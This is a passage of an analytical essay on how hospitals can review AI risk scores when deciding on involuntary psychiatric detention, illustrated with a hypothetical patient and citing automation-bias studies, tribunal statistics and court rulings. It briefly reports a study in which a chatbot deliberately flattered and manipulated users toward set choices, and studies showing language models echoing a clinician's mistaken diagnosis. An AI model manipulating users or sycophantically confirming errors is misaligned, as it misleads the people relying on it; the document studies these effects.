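The hospital should decide what a tool is for before switching it on. For each patient, the reviewer then has to check only whether the patient belongs to the group on whom the developers tested the tool, and whether the event it predicts bears on the decision. The Danish model, for example, makes no prediction for anyone detained in the previous two years, and PRIME's developers tested it on people already in hospital. If the tool doesn't fit the patient, the reviewer should not open its output.

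Checking the inputs takes longer. Nobody can verify 1,828 predictors while a patient waits, but someone can look up the few entries that would matter most to a detention decision, such as past violence, past detentions, police contacts and current medication. They should check that each entry belongs to the right patient, gives the date the event happened and matches the original record.

Police entries need particular care because officers and clinicians write for different purposes. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems in policing*, a review of the alerts that police and health services use in mental health crises, lists information sharing between authorities as one of the main reasons police adopt them. A note that an officer wrote to protect colleagues visiting a home can later count as evidence in a clinic. Police involvement may also affect a score through staff ratings.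 In the Toronto study of those ratings, patients who arrived with the police were more likely to be rated high-risk, according to Psychiatric News' *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024). A program that uses both the police entry and the staff rating may count the same encounter twice.

A nurse or records officer who will not decide the case should do this check, because a psychiatrist who sees which entries produced a flag has in effect seen the flag. The case for the check rests on reasoning rather than studies. The program cannot tell that an entry has the wrong date, but a person with the original record often can.

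Paul is an adult in an emergency department, the group the program is meant for, so the nurse moves on to the entries. The police entry gives no date for the incident itself, so she asks the police for the original. They have not replied by the time the psychiatrist is ready, so she marks the entry "date unverified" on a sheet that stays with the closed output.

### Examining the patient and judging first

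The law already requires doctors to examine the patient. Doing so before they read the score is meant to keep it from anchoring their judgment. *Suicide Risk Assessments*, a critique of risk prediction, argues that a "high risk" rating can carry unjustified weight when a clinician is unsure whether to restrict someone's liberty. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it concerns the patients psychiatrists disagree about.

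Keeping the score out of sight avoids relying on a psychiatrist's willpower to set it aside. Even conscientious psychiatrists may be too confident that they can. The *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) notes that forensic evaluators may see bias as a failing of unethical or incompetent colleagues, although ethical and competent people have cognitive biases too. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study that worked with ophthalmologists to explore ways to reduce anchoring, one doctor said, "When a case first arrives, I don't want to hear anyone else's diagnosis."

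The reviewer should judge each legal criterion separately, because a score bears on only one or two of them. A prediction of violence is no evidence that treatment is available or that the patient would refuse it at home. If the only question on the form is "detain or not?", a high score can influence the whole answer. This argument also rests on the structure of the law, whereas researchers have tested the value of recording a judgement first.

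Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its answers at once reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On the findings experts agree on most easily, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%).

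Judging first therefore seems to protect reviewers against bad advice but also to make them reject some good advice. The groups were very small, and the accuracy differences are uncertain. For findings critical to the animal's health, the order made almost no difference, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those anyway. Psychiatrists may take similar care over detention, and judging first would then help less.

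*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) supports this with an experiment on 199 lay people. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion. These obstacles, known as cognitive forcing, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Fogliato's radiologists also found the AI less useful when they had to judge first, so a hospital that chooses a layout by staff preference may end up with the one that protects patients least.

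The largest test with doctors gives less support to judging a case before consulting the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors up to six written diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 85% when they consulted the AI before making their own assessment, 82% when they consulted it afterwards, and 75% without AI. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

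That result doesn't settle whether psychiatrists should assess a detention case before reading the AI's advice. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so a doctor who anchored on it usually gained. The AI and the doctors were also doing the same task. Predicting violence or readmission is a different task from deciding whether a patient meets the legal test for detention, and nobody can show that a program that makes such predictions judges detention better than psychiatrists do. Reading the advice first may improve the average decision when the advice is usually right and addresses the question the doctor has to decide. Detention meets neither condition reliably, and the law calls for the doctor's own opinion in any case. There is moderate evidence that judging first reduces deference to the AI, but only weak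 evidence that it makes decisions more accurate.

When clinicians record their judgement first, a language model that sees it can anchor on it. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. When those answers were already in the conversation, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them.

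Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases. Reasoning from a simulated clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis made the models, on average, 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro showed almost no drop. A psychiatrist may take a model's fluent restatement of their own mistaken view as confirmation. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either is given the other's, but adds that this idea remains untested.

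The same precaution makes sense for risk scores calculated from clinical notes, as in the Danish model. If the psychiatrist's new note enters the record before the program calculates the score, the score may partly reflect that psychiatrist's opinion. The program should therefore finalize the score before the examination and keep it sealed.

Patients may also care about the order. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* used written scenarios, none of which involved detention. People were averse to doctors who used diagnostic AI, but not when the doctor had first made an independent assessment.

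The psychiatrist who sees Paul spends forty minutes with him and his sister. Paul is frightened and suspicious but threatens nobody, and his sister says she has never felt unsafe with him. He refuses to stay in hospital. At 14:40 the psychiatrist records a judgement on each criterion, with "unsure" as a permitted answer, and locks the form. If someone had already told her about the flag, she would have had to note that on the form, because her judgement would no longer be fully independent.

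### What the output should look like

The psychiatrist can now open the AI's output. How much it influences her decision may depend on whether it describes a risk or recommends an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on this difference, set in mental health crises.

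In 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 lay people each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in distress. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or the police, with instructions to choose the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group decided without AI, and the others received advice from a language model. In half of the groups that received advice, the researchers had biased the model to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants got prescriptive advice, which told them to call for police or medical help. Others got descriptive advice, which either flagged a risk of violence or gave no flag.

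Without AI, neither clinicians nor lay people treated the men differently by race or religion. With biased prescriptive advice, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for those whose religion the summary did not mention. Lay people responded similarly, so clinical training did not visibly protect against the bias. With biased descriptive flags, neither group showed a significant difference. In MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam attributes this to the fact that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation".

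Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, and a significant result in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. A rough calculation from their published intervals suggests that the difference in clinicians' racial gap between the two styles (1.54 and 1.12) could be due to chance. The gap for Muslim men probably does differ between the styles. The styles differed most clearly in how far clinicians followed the biased model. A prescriptive recommendation to call the police nearly tripled their odds of doing so, while a descriptive flag had no detectable effect.

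Descriptive wording also weakens good advice. Among clinicians who saw the unbiased model, a prescriptive recommendation multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. The biased model also produced more suggestions to call the police overall, and the researchers think clinicians may have ignored its flags because there were too many, so flags from a model with a subtler bias might still influence decisions. The summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have put participants on their guard and led them to hide prejudices they would show in practice.

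Leaving doctors more freedom does not always improve their decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians were given difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose the best option in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw a list of treatments to avoid. Neither figure differed significantly from the 47.1% that physicians achieved without AI.

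A physician who always followed the AI's recommendations in these cases would have been right only 31.8% of the time. Many physicians who received a bad recommendation chose a similar treatment instead, such as a somewhat different dose of fluid, and that treatment was often a good one. They seem to have used the advice as a starting point for their own thinking.

This experiment doesn't contradict Adam's, because all three of its formats gave treatment advice and none just described a risk. It also depended on doctors being able to choose an option close to the recommended one. A doctor treating sepsis can halve a dose, but a recommendation to detain leaves less to adjust. For detention, the evidence favours a descriptive output, though this comes from one large experiment on a related decision. The evidence doesn't support replacing a recommendation with a longer list of things to consider.

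An AI recommendation can also be shown with a warning about its reliability. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their earlier trial. In the new study, 72 physicians trained in AI each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating averaged assessments by three other language models from different developers.

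Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a display can help doctors handle wrong advice, although the interval includes quite small benefits. They saw the accuracy figure and the colours together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them worked. The display's value also depends on how often the three checking models are right, because a green light beside a wrong recommendation could make it more persuasive.

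The wording of accuracy information may also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people classified made-up tissue samples with a biased AI. They followed the AI less when told how often it was wrong than when told how often it was right, although the two figures carry the same information. The screen for the Danish model might therefore show that about 32 of every 50 flags are not followed by detention, and omit that the model classifies 94% of discharges correctly.

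Traffic-light labels for reliability need adapting before psychiatrists use them. In Qazi's trial, red meant that the recommendation was unreliable, but a busy emergency department doctor who saw red next to a patient's name could easily think it meant the patient was dangerous. A plain sentence saying that the recommendation is unreliable would be safer. It should appear with the entries that triggered the warning, so that the reviewer can look them up. However, Jacobs and colleagues' results for explained recommendations suggest that listing these entries is not a safeguard by itself.

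Paul's psychiatrist opens the tool's output and sees a flag for risk of violence and no recommendation. She reads below the flag that most patients the tool flags in this department do not become violent. The main reason listed is the police entry of "October 2026", and the nurse has noted beside it that nobody has confirmed the date.

### Reconciling the two judgements in writing

After opening the AI's output, the reviewer may defer to it too readily, or may just glance at it and keep their first judgement. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who had recorded their own answers changed only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. A locked first judgement can thus become the final one, so the form has to make the reviewer reconsider it.

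The review can use a few specific questions. What does the output add to the examination? Is the entry behind it true and current, and which legal criterion does it concern? Would the reviewer reach the same decision without it? The questions should be the same whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the output, so that agreeing is no easier than overriding. There is also a case for requiring reviewers who move towards detention after opening the output to justify the change with a verified fact about the patient, not just the score.

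Evidence that such prompts improve decisions is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 lay people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. At set points, the chatbot used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to steer them to a particular choice. Without a warning, they complied 71.7% of the time. A warning that appeared at that moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warning. Writing may have used up attention that participants needed for the choice, but the experiment did not measure attention. With only 30 people per group, it could also have missed a modest effect.

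Other ways of making people think look more promising, although the evidence for them also comes from simple tasks. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected short texts. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they were given only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest. An incomplete explanation would be hard to defend to a patient facing detention, who may have a right to the full one. A hospital could get a similar effect by asking the reviewer to find the original of the most important entry before continuing with the form.

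Everett's system set out where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors did better with it than without AI, but no group used the AI without the comparison, so the comparison's own contribution is unknown. In 8% of cases, doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted the AI. The evidence that the reconciliation step improves accuracy is therefore weak. The stronger reason for it is legal. Doctors who recommend detention must give their reasons, and a record of what they changed after seeing the AI's output shows where those reasons came from.

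Paul's psychiatrist asks the police for the original entry again, and this time she gets it. In 2017 a neighbour reported shouting, and officers forced the door and found Paul standing in his kitchen with a knife. They made no arrest. The table shows her judgements before and after she received the entry.

| Criterion for section 3 | First judgement, 14:40 | After reading the output and the original entry, 15:20 |
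|---|---|---|
| Mental disorder of a nature or degree that makes hospital treatment appropriate | Yes: he has relapsed and hardly sleeps | Unchanged |
| Appropriate treatment is available | Yes: the tablets that worked before | Unchanged |
| Treatment is necessary for his health or safety | Yes: he drinks very little because he fears poison | Unchanged |
| Treatment is necessary to protect others | Not shown: no threats, and his sister feels safe | Not shown: the incident is nine years old and no one was hurt |
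| He cannot get the treatment without detention | Unsure: he refuses to stay, but nobody has offered treatment at home | Still unsure |

The old incident is still part of Paul's history, and the psychiatrist keeps it in her notes with the correct date, but it is weak evidence of his state this afternoon. She can't tell whether the program would still flag him without the error, because it won't recalculate the score until the hospital has corrected the record overnight.

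### Trying the less restrictive options

A reviewer learns more by offering home treatment and seeing what the patient does than by writing "would not engage with home treatment", even though that note can meet the duty to consider alternatives to detention on paper. The case for offering the treatment rests on the law and on argument, with added support from findings in Allegheny County that detention may harm patients who are borderline cases for detention.

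Physicians in the sepsis experiment corrected bad recommendations by choosing a nearby alternative, which they could do because the alternatives were in front of them. A form that offers only "detain" and "discharge" leaves out the choices in between, such as a voluntary stay, daily visits from a crisis team or a few nights with a relative. Listing the options available that evening might help reviewers respond to a warning with something short of detention. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in that study was choosing between hospital and home.

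Paul turns down a voluntary bed. He agrees to take a tablet if his sister watches, then takes it and drinks from a sealed bottle. His sister can stay with him for a week, and the crisis team has room for two visits a day, starting tonight. The psychiatrist now thinks he can get treatment without detention. But she has known him for less than two hours, and the screen still shows a flag that she can only partly explain.

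### Asking a clinician who has not seen the output

If a psychiatrist disagrees with a program's recommendation and the hospital wants a second opinion, the colleague who gives it should examine the patient without knowing the recommendation or the psychiatrist's conclusion. A colleague who has read the program's score may anchor on it, as the first reviewer might have, and doctors also defer to human experts. The colleague should still get all the verified facts, including any that the program's output brought to light.

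The recommendation to refer some cases to a colleague rests on argument, but one finding shows why the hospital should not leave referral to the reviewer's discretion. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who disagreed with the AI were less likely to want a colleague's opinion if they had made their own judgement before seeing its answers than if they had seen them from the start. Committing to a judgement may have made them surer of it. Under a fixed rule, referral would not depend on how sure the reviewer feels. The case could go to a colleague whenever a warning that bears on a legal criterion remains unexplained, or whenever the reviewer has moved towards detention after opening the AI's output.

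English law already requires two doctors for most detentions, so having one of them form an opinion before seeing the AI's output need not require an extra examination. Later reviewers have the same problem of independence.

A second psychiatrist sees Paul and his sister that evening. The psychiatrist knows about the 2017 incident, the tablet and the crisis team's offer, but not about the flag or her colleague's opinion. She also concludes that Paul can be treated at home, and he leaves with his sister. The nurse reports the date error so that the hospital can correct it and look for other patients whose police entries changed in the same transfer.

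The steps don't guarantee a good outcome. Paul might still stop his tablets on the second day. If the police had confirmed that the incident happened in October, the psychiatrist would have learned something important from the output, and the same procedure could have ended with Paul's detention.

### When there is no time

The experiments suggest that recording a judgement first would add little to the work of emergency staff, who could reasonably object that they have no time for all these steps. Fogliato's radiologists averaged about three minutes per image whether or not they judged first. In Everett's trial, the doctors who judged first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds when the researchers left out six participants who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute and a half would fit even within Pennsylvania's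 two-hour limit. Checking records and bringing in a colleague take much longer, but much of the time goes to the examination, which the law requires with or without AI.

Time pressure is also a reason to be more careful with the AI's output. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in about 7% of cases. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the experts relied more heavily on the AI and their errors were larger. Estimating a percentage is very different from judging a person, and other research on time pressure has produced conflicting results. Still, the study does not suggest that a hurried doctor can safely rely more on the AI.

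If someone is in immediate danger, staff should act on what they can see and hear, using the short-term emergency powers the law provides. They can leave the score closed, because a doctor who has no time to check it can't use it well. The full review should take place before anyone recommends a longer detention.

### When the warning is true

Another objection is that keeping the output closed might delay a true and urgent warning. How much a delay matters depends on how far ahead the model predicts. The Danish model looks 180 days ahead, so waiting an hour makes no practical difference. For PRIME, which predicts events in the next 24 hours, an hour is about 4% of the period, and a patient could attack someone or attempt suicide in that hour.

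The hospital can reduce this risk by treating facts and scores differently. If a patient has taken an overdose or threatened someone with a weapon today, everyone who deals with the patient should know at once, whatever system the information came from. The person deciding the case can see the score later. Someone else, such as the nurse who checked the inputs, can see the flag immediately, keep the patient under observation and interrupt the examination if a verified fact makes it unsafe to continue. So that these precautions don't reveal the flag, the department could take the same basic ones for every assessment, such as having a second member of staff nearby.

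The nurse may still misjudge what is urgent, and a psychiatrist who had seen the flag earlier might have asked a better question. The psychiatrist can ask it after opening the output if the patient is still there, so the department should not let the patient leave between the first judgement and the reconciliation unless it has no legal power to stop them.

### When reasons become boilerplate

Written reasons can become a formality. The declarations in Frits Winterwerp's case were identical, though they were written long before copy-and-paste or language models. Adding boxes to a form may simply produce more standard phrases.

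Asking reviewers for particulars makes it harder for them to give boilerplate reasons. "Risk to others considered" fits any patient, whereas the date of an incident, the name of the person who confirmed it and the patient's answer to a specific offer fit only one. A locked time stamp prevents reviewers from writing their first judgement after reading the AI's score. The hospital should not let language models write the reasons, even if it lets them draft the rest of the report, and should limit the reasons to a few lines so that a tired doctor can write them.

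The objection is right that the form cannot prove the doctor thought about the case. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way to assess how mentally engaged people are when they decide with a machine's help. They propose a questionnaire, but psychiatrists who rubber-stamp outputs may not admit it or even know it. Only an audit that includes outputs known to be wrong can show whether reviewers catch them. The form is still useful to the patient, because Paul or his lawyer could check and dispute a dated claim about a police incident.

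## Second doctors, tribunals and the patient's challenge

Paul could dispute the 2017 police entry because the psychiatrist's form showed where it came from. AI outputs are often harder to trace because no record links them to what followed. An alert prompts a phone call, the call leads to an emergency hold, and the hold becomes an entry in the patient's chart. A doctor who reads that entry years later learns that the patient was once detained, but not that an AI alert started the process.

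### How an alert becomes a medical history

Each step from the alert to the discharge summary loses information. The program produces a probability, or a flag with a measurable share of false alarms. The person who phones the crisis team reports "high risk". The clinician who orders the hold records a legal ground, such as danger to self, and the discharge summary lists an involuntary admission. By then nothing in the record shows how likely the original alert was to be wrong.

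A single alert may also lead to a police note, an emergency record and a discharge summary, which a reviewer could count as three separate pieces of evidence. If a false alarm leads to detention, a risk score that draws on past detentions could remain higher for years as a result.

Records can be used by people far removed from those who wrote them. *The Digital Turn in Mental Health and Disability Law* (Gooding and Maker, 2024) describes how Canadian police passed on information about people who had harmed themselves or attempted suicide. The information reached US border authorities, who used it to refuse several Canadians entry.

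The first steps of the chain are visible in Florida's schools. Gaggle, a monitoring program, scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs that they might hurt themselves or others, and alerts officials. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press report, Lurye (2025) found that the school safety programme in Polk County, a district with more than 100,000 pupils, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. The alerts led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

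Officers gave those figures at public school board meetings. Lurye cites no written record that confirms them, and the district did not comment. If they are right, about one alert in seven ended in an involuntary examination. The figures don't show how many of the children were in danger, so an alert that prevented a suicide counts the same as one triggered by a joke.

School officials in another district, Lawrence, Kansas, did check their alerts. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and the officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms from homework. One former pupil said the program flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Lawrence rate can't be applied to Polk County's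 72 cases, because people there presumably dismissed the most obvious false alarms before anyone called for an examination.

A published case illustrates what can happen in a hospital. Its author, a clinician, composed it from past experience, so it does not describe one real patient. An ambulance brings a confused 45-year-old man to an emergency department after someone finds him wandering in the street. The physician opens his record and sees a flashing alert for high suicide risk and a flag for violence. The record also mentions psychosis and stimulant use. Other patients are waiting and a trauma case is minutes away, so the physician examines the man briefly, places him on a psychiatric hold and consults psychiatry. The man goes to a locked ward. The next day he develops a fever, and a nurse finds an infected wound on his thigh. His confusion was delirium, probably from sepsis.

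The legal ground for the hold was grave disability, meaning that the man could not look after himself, rather than suicide or violence, the two risks in the alerts. Doctors could only have taken from the alerts what kind of problem to look for, and the hold paperwork would show no sign of them. It is unclear from the case whether AI produced the alerts, but a flag from a prediction model would appear on the same screen. Doctors also miss physical illness without any flag. In a review of 1,953 admissions to one psychiatric unit, about 3% of the patients had a medical disorder that explained their symptoms.

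The simplest protection is to record how a hold began. The entry could include the program's name, the date of the alert and the examination findings. Because knowing about the alert could influence the next reviewer, the hospital could keep the entry with the program's withheld output until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

### When a second reviewer helps

The man with sepsis saw two doctors before he reached the ward. The second, a psychiatric consultant, also failed to take an adequate history or do a full examination, and probably started from the emergency physician's view that the problem was psychiatric. The nurse had new evidence, a fever and a wound.

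A hypothetical example shows how much a second reviewer's independence matters. Suppose a program produces 100 wrong outputs and each reviewer, working alone, catches 60% of them. The first reviewer misses 40. If the second judges independently, she catches 60% of those 40, leaving 16. If she reads her colleague's opinion first and finds it reassuring, she might catch only 10% of the 40, leaving 36, just four fewer than with one reviewer.

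Nobody has measured these rates for detention, and the figure of one tenth may be too pessimistic. But it is plausible, because doctors defer to wrong advice from human experts as well as from AI.

Two doctors who form their opinions separately can still miss the same errors if they rely on the same bad record. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors are like the wrong date on Paul's police entry, which no one can detect without the original document. Each doctor still catches 60 of the other 70. On average, both doctors miss only one or two of those 70, but they also both miss all 30 hidden errors, so about 31 go undetected instead of 16. The second reviewer therefore needs some evidence of her own, such as a separate interview, a call to a different relative or a look at the original entry.

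The sum also assumes that one refusal stops the output, which is roughly how detention works in England, where three people must normally agree. Three independent reviewers who each caught 60% would let only about 6 of the 100 errors through. But English law allows the two doctors to examine the patient together, and a joint interview followed by an informal discussion can make their opinions less independent. Second opinions on medication raise the same problem.

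### How often tribunals and judges disagree with doctors

The next reviewers are tribunals and courts, which were checking clinicians' decisions long before software influenced them. *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25*, by England's health and care regulator, CQC, reports that patients made 29,335 applications against detention that year. The tribunal ordered some form of discharge in 1,631 cases and refused it in 15,326, a discharge rate of about 10%, in line with past years. CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24* reports that remote hearings have not affected the rate.

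| Patients | Applications | Discharged by a clinician before the hearing | Discharged by the tribunal | Not discharged | Tribunal discharge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2 (assessment) | 10,326 | 3,662 | 621 | 5,185 | 11% |
| Section 3 and other unrestricted | 15,842 | 5,652 | 421 | 8,761 | 5% |
| Restricted | 3,167 | 9 | 589 | 1,380 | 30% |
| All | 29,335 | 9,323 | 1,631 | 15,326 | 10% |

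Restricted patients are mostly offenders whom a criminal court has sent to hospital under special controls. CQC's text gives their rate as around 37%, but its table gives 30%.

Parry, Turkheimer and Hundley (1992), in *A Comparison of Commitment and Recommitment Hearings*, observed 374 hearings at a Virginia state hospital in the summer of 1988. First commitment hearings lasted 16.7 minutes on average. Hearings to renew a commitment lasted 10.5 minutes, although the patients had by then spent an average of 7.8 years in hospital.

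Virginia's hearings were still short two decades later. Judges filled in a questionnaire on every commitment hearing held in May 2007. According to preliminary results in The Washington Times (2007), about 60% of the hearings took less than 15 minutes and virtually all took less than half an hour. The Commission on Mental Health Law Reform's *2009 progress report* (2009) puts the full survey at 1,526 hearings.

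The judges whom Parry and colleagues observed ordered involuntary hospital treatment about as often as clinical examiners recommended it. In first hearings, examiners recommended it in 70.0% of cases and judges ordered it in 69.5%. For renewals, the figures were 98.9% and 98.4%. These totals don't prove that judge and examiner agreed about each patient. They must have agreed in at least 179 of the 184 renewal cases, but they could have disagreed much more often in first hearings.

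The study's other findings are more troubling than the agreement. Nobody at the hearing presented explicit evidence for 40.5% of the legal criteria on which judges based a commitment. Lawyers questioned the examiner's conclusions in only 7% of hearings. The only patient released outright at a renewal hearing was one of two patients in the study who had a private lawyer. But two judges heard all 374 cases between them, so the results may reflect their habits more than the practice of American courts.

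Judges behaved very differently in a North Carolina study, *Judicial Decisions in Civil Commitment* (Hiday, 1983), which analysed 442 hearings from 1979 at which witnesses appeared. Psychiatrists recommended commitment in 85.3% of them and judges ordered it in 56.6%, so in at least 28.7% of cases the judge rejected a psychiatrist's recommendation to commit. Evidence of dangerous behaviour explained more of the judges' decisions than the psychiatrist's recommendation did. Judges did not commit the patient in 23 of the 28 cases where a relative told the court that the family wanted the patient home.

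Hiday excluded 514 cases that had no formal hearing. Most were no test of the judge's independence, because the psychiatrists already favoured release or a less coercive option. Her results suggest that judges do disagree with doctors when they hear witnesses describe what the patient did. This matters for reviewing AI recommendations because a witness can supply facts that did not come from the software.

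The outcome of a hearing can depend heavily on which court holds it. The Commission on Mental Health Law Reform's *Civil Commitment Hearings* covers 21,549 first hearings in Virginia between July 2009 and June 2010. Courts dismissed 19.5% of the cases overall. The district court in Galax dismissed 476 of 556, while the one in Staunton, the city where Parry and colleagues had watched their hearings, dismissed one of 129. Patients probably differ between districts, but it is hard to believe they differ enough to explain this gap.

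These American figures all predate current AI tools, and the newest is 16 years old. They show how strong the safeguard was without AI, so they can't tell us how courts respond to a risk score.

### What a low reversal rate can mean

A 10% discharge rate, or a judge who nearly always agrees with the examiner, is not enough alone to show that the reviewers are rubber-stamping. Suppose 100 patients reach a tribunal and five of them should go free. The tribunal will reverse 5% of decisions whether it discharges those five or misses them all and wrongly discharges five others.

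The tribunal's discharge rate also depends on which patients reach a hearing. In England, clinicians discharged 9,323 patients who had applied to the tribunal but had not yet had their hearing, almost six times as many as the tribunal discharged. Some of those patients would have been discharged anyway. For others, the approaching hearing may have led a clinician to reconsider a weak case for detention, an effect of the tribunal that the rate doesn't capture.

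The figures for restricted patients support this explanation. A clinician generally can't discharge these patients without the Justice Secretary's consent, and only nine were discharged this way. Those who are ready to leave therefore wait for the tribunal, which discharges restricted patients at three times the average rate. The tribunal can also release them on conditions, which may make discharge seem less risky, so the filtering is probably only part of the reason.

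American courts also hear only a selected group of cases. *Process Analysis of Judges' Commitment Decisions* describes the Massachusetts procedure for certain voluntary patients who give notice that they want to leave. The psychiatrist has three days to decide whether to petition for commitment, and a judge considers the case only if the psychiatrist petitions. If psychiatrists petition only when the evidence is strong, a good judge will agree with them most of the time.

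A high reversal rate is no better evidence of careful review than a low one. Galax's judges may have been unusually careful, or they may have dismissed cases that other courts would rightly have upheld. What happened in the hearing is more informative, and the judges were found to have relied on criteria without any stated evidence, which is hard to excuse.

A stable discharge rate could also hide a new problem. If a hospital's wrongful detentions doubled after it adopted a risk tool, a tribunal that didn't notice the extra errors might keep discharging one patient in ten.

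### What courts have said about risk tools

The best-known judgments on risk tools come from criminal justice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

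The company kept secret how it weighted the different factors. Loomis argued that he therefore could not test the accuracy of the evidence against him, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the program should not have taken his sex into account. The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

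The court limited how judges may use the tool. They may not let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies have questioned whether it overstates minority offenders' risk.

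The requirement for independent reasons is more useful than the warnings. A judge who reads that a tool may be biased doesn't know how far to discount its score. The court did not require an error rate, which would help more than a warning.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada came closer to examining whether the tools worked. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools that the Canadian prison service used on him, arguing that nobody had shown them to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. The Court held that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used about prisoners was accurate. The service had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without investigating.

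Ewert had to show only that the prison service had failed to check whether the scores were accurate, not that they were wrong, which would have been hard to prove from prison. His constitutional claims failed, and the court granted only a declaration that the prison service had broken the law. A hospital that used PRIME for First Nations patients would have reason to read the judgment closely, because the tool missed most events in a small test on that group.

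Neither judgment carries over directly to psychiatric detention. A criminal court can sentence someone only after the state proves a crime beyond reasonable doubt or the defendant admits one, and the offence limits the punishment. A detained patient need not have done anything unlawful. Future harm can be one of the grounds for detention, so a risk score bears on whether the state may hold the person at all. A court therefore has more reason to admit the score as relevant, and also more reason to insist that other evidence prove the case.

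A prison sentence is based on a past offence, which doesn't change, but psychiatric detention is lawful only as long as its grounds last, so a score from three months ago is weaker evidence at every renewal. *Ewert* also rested on a prison statute, so a patient would need another legal basis for the same argument, such as the *Tameside* duty of inquiry or data protection law.

### What a patient needs to contest an output

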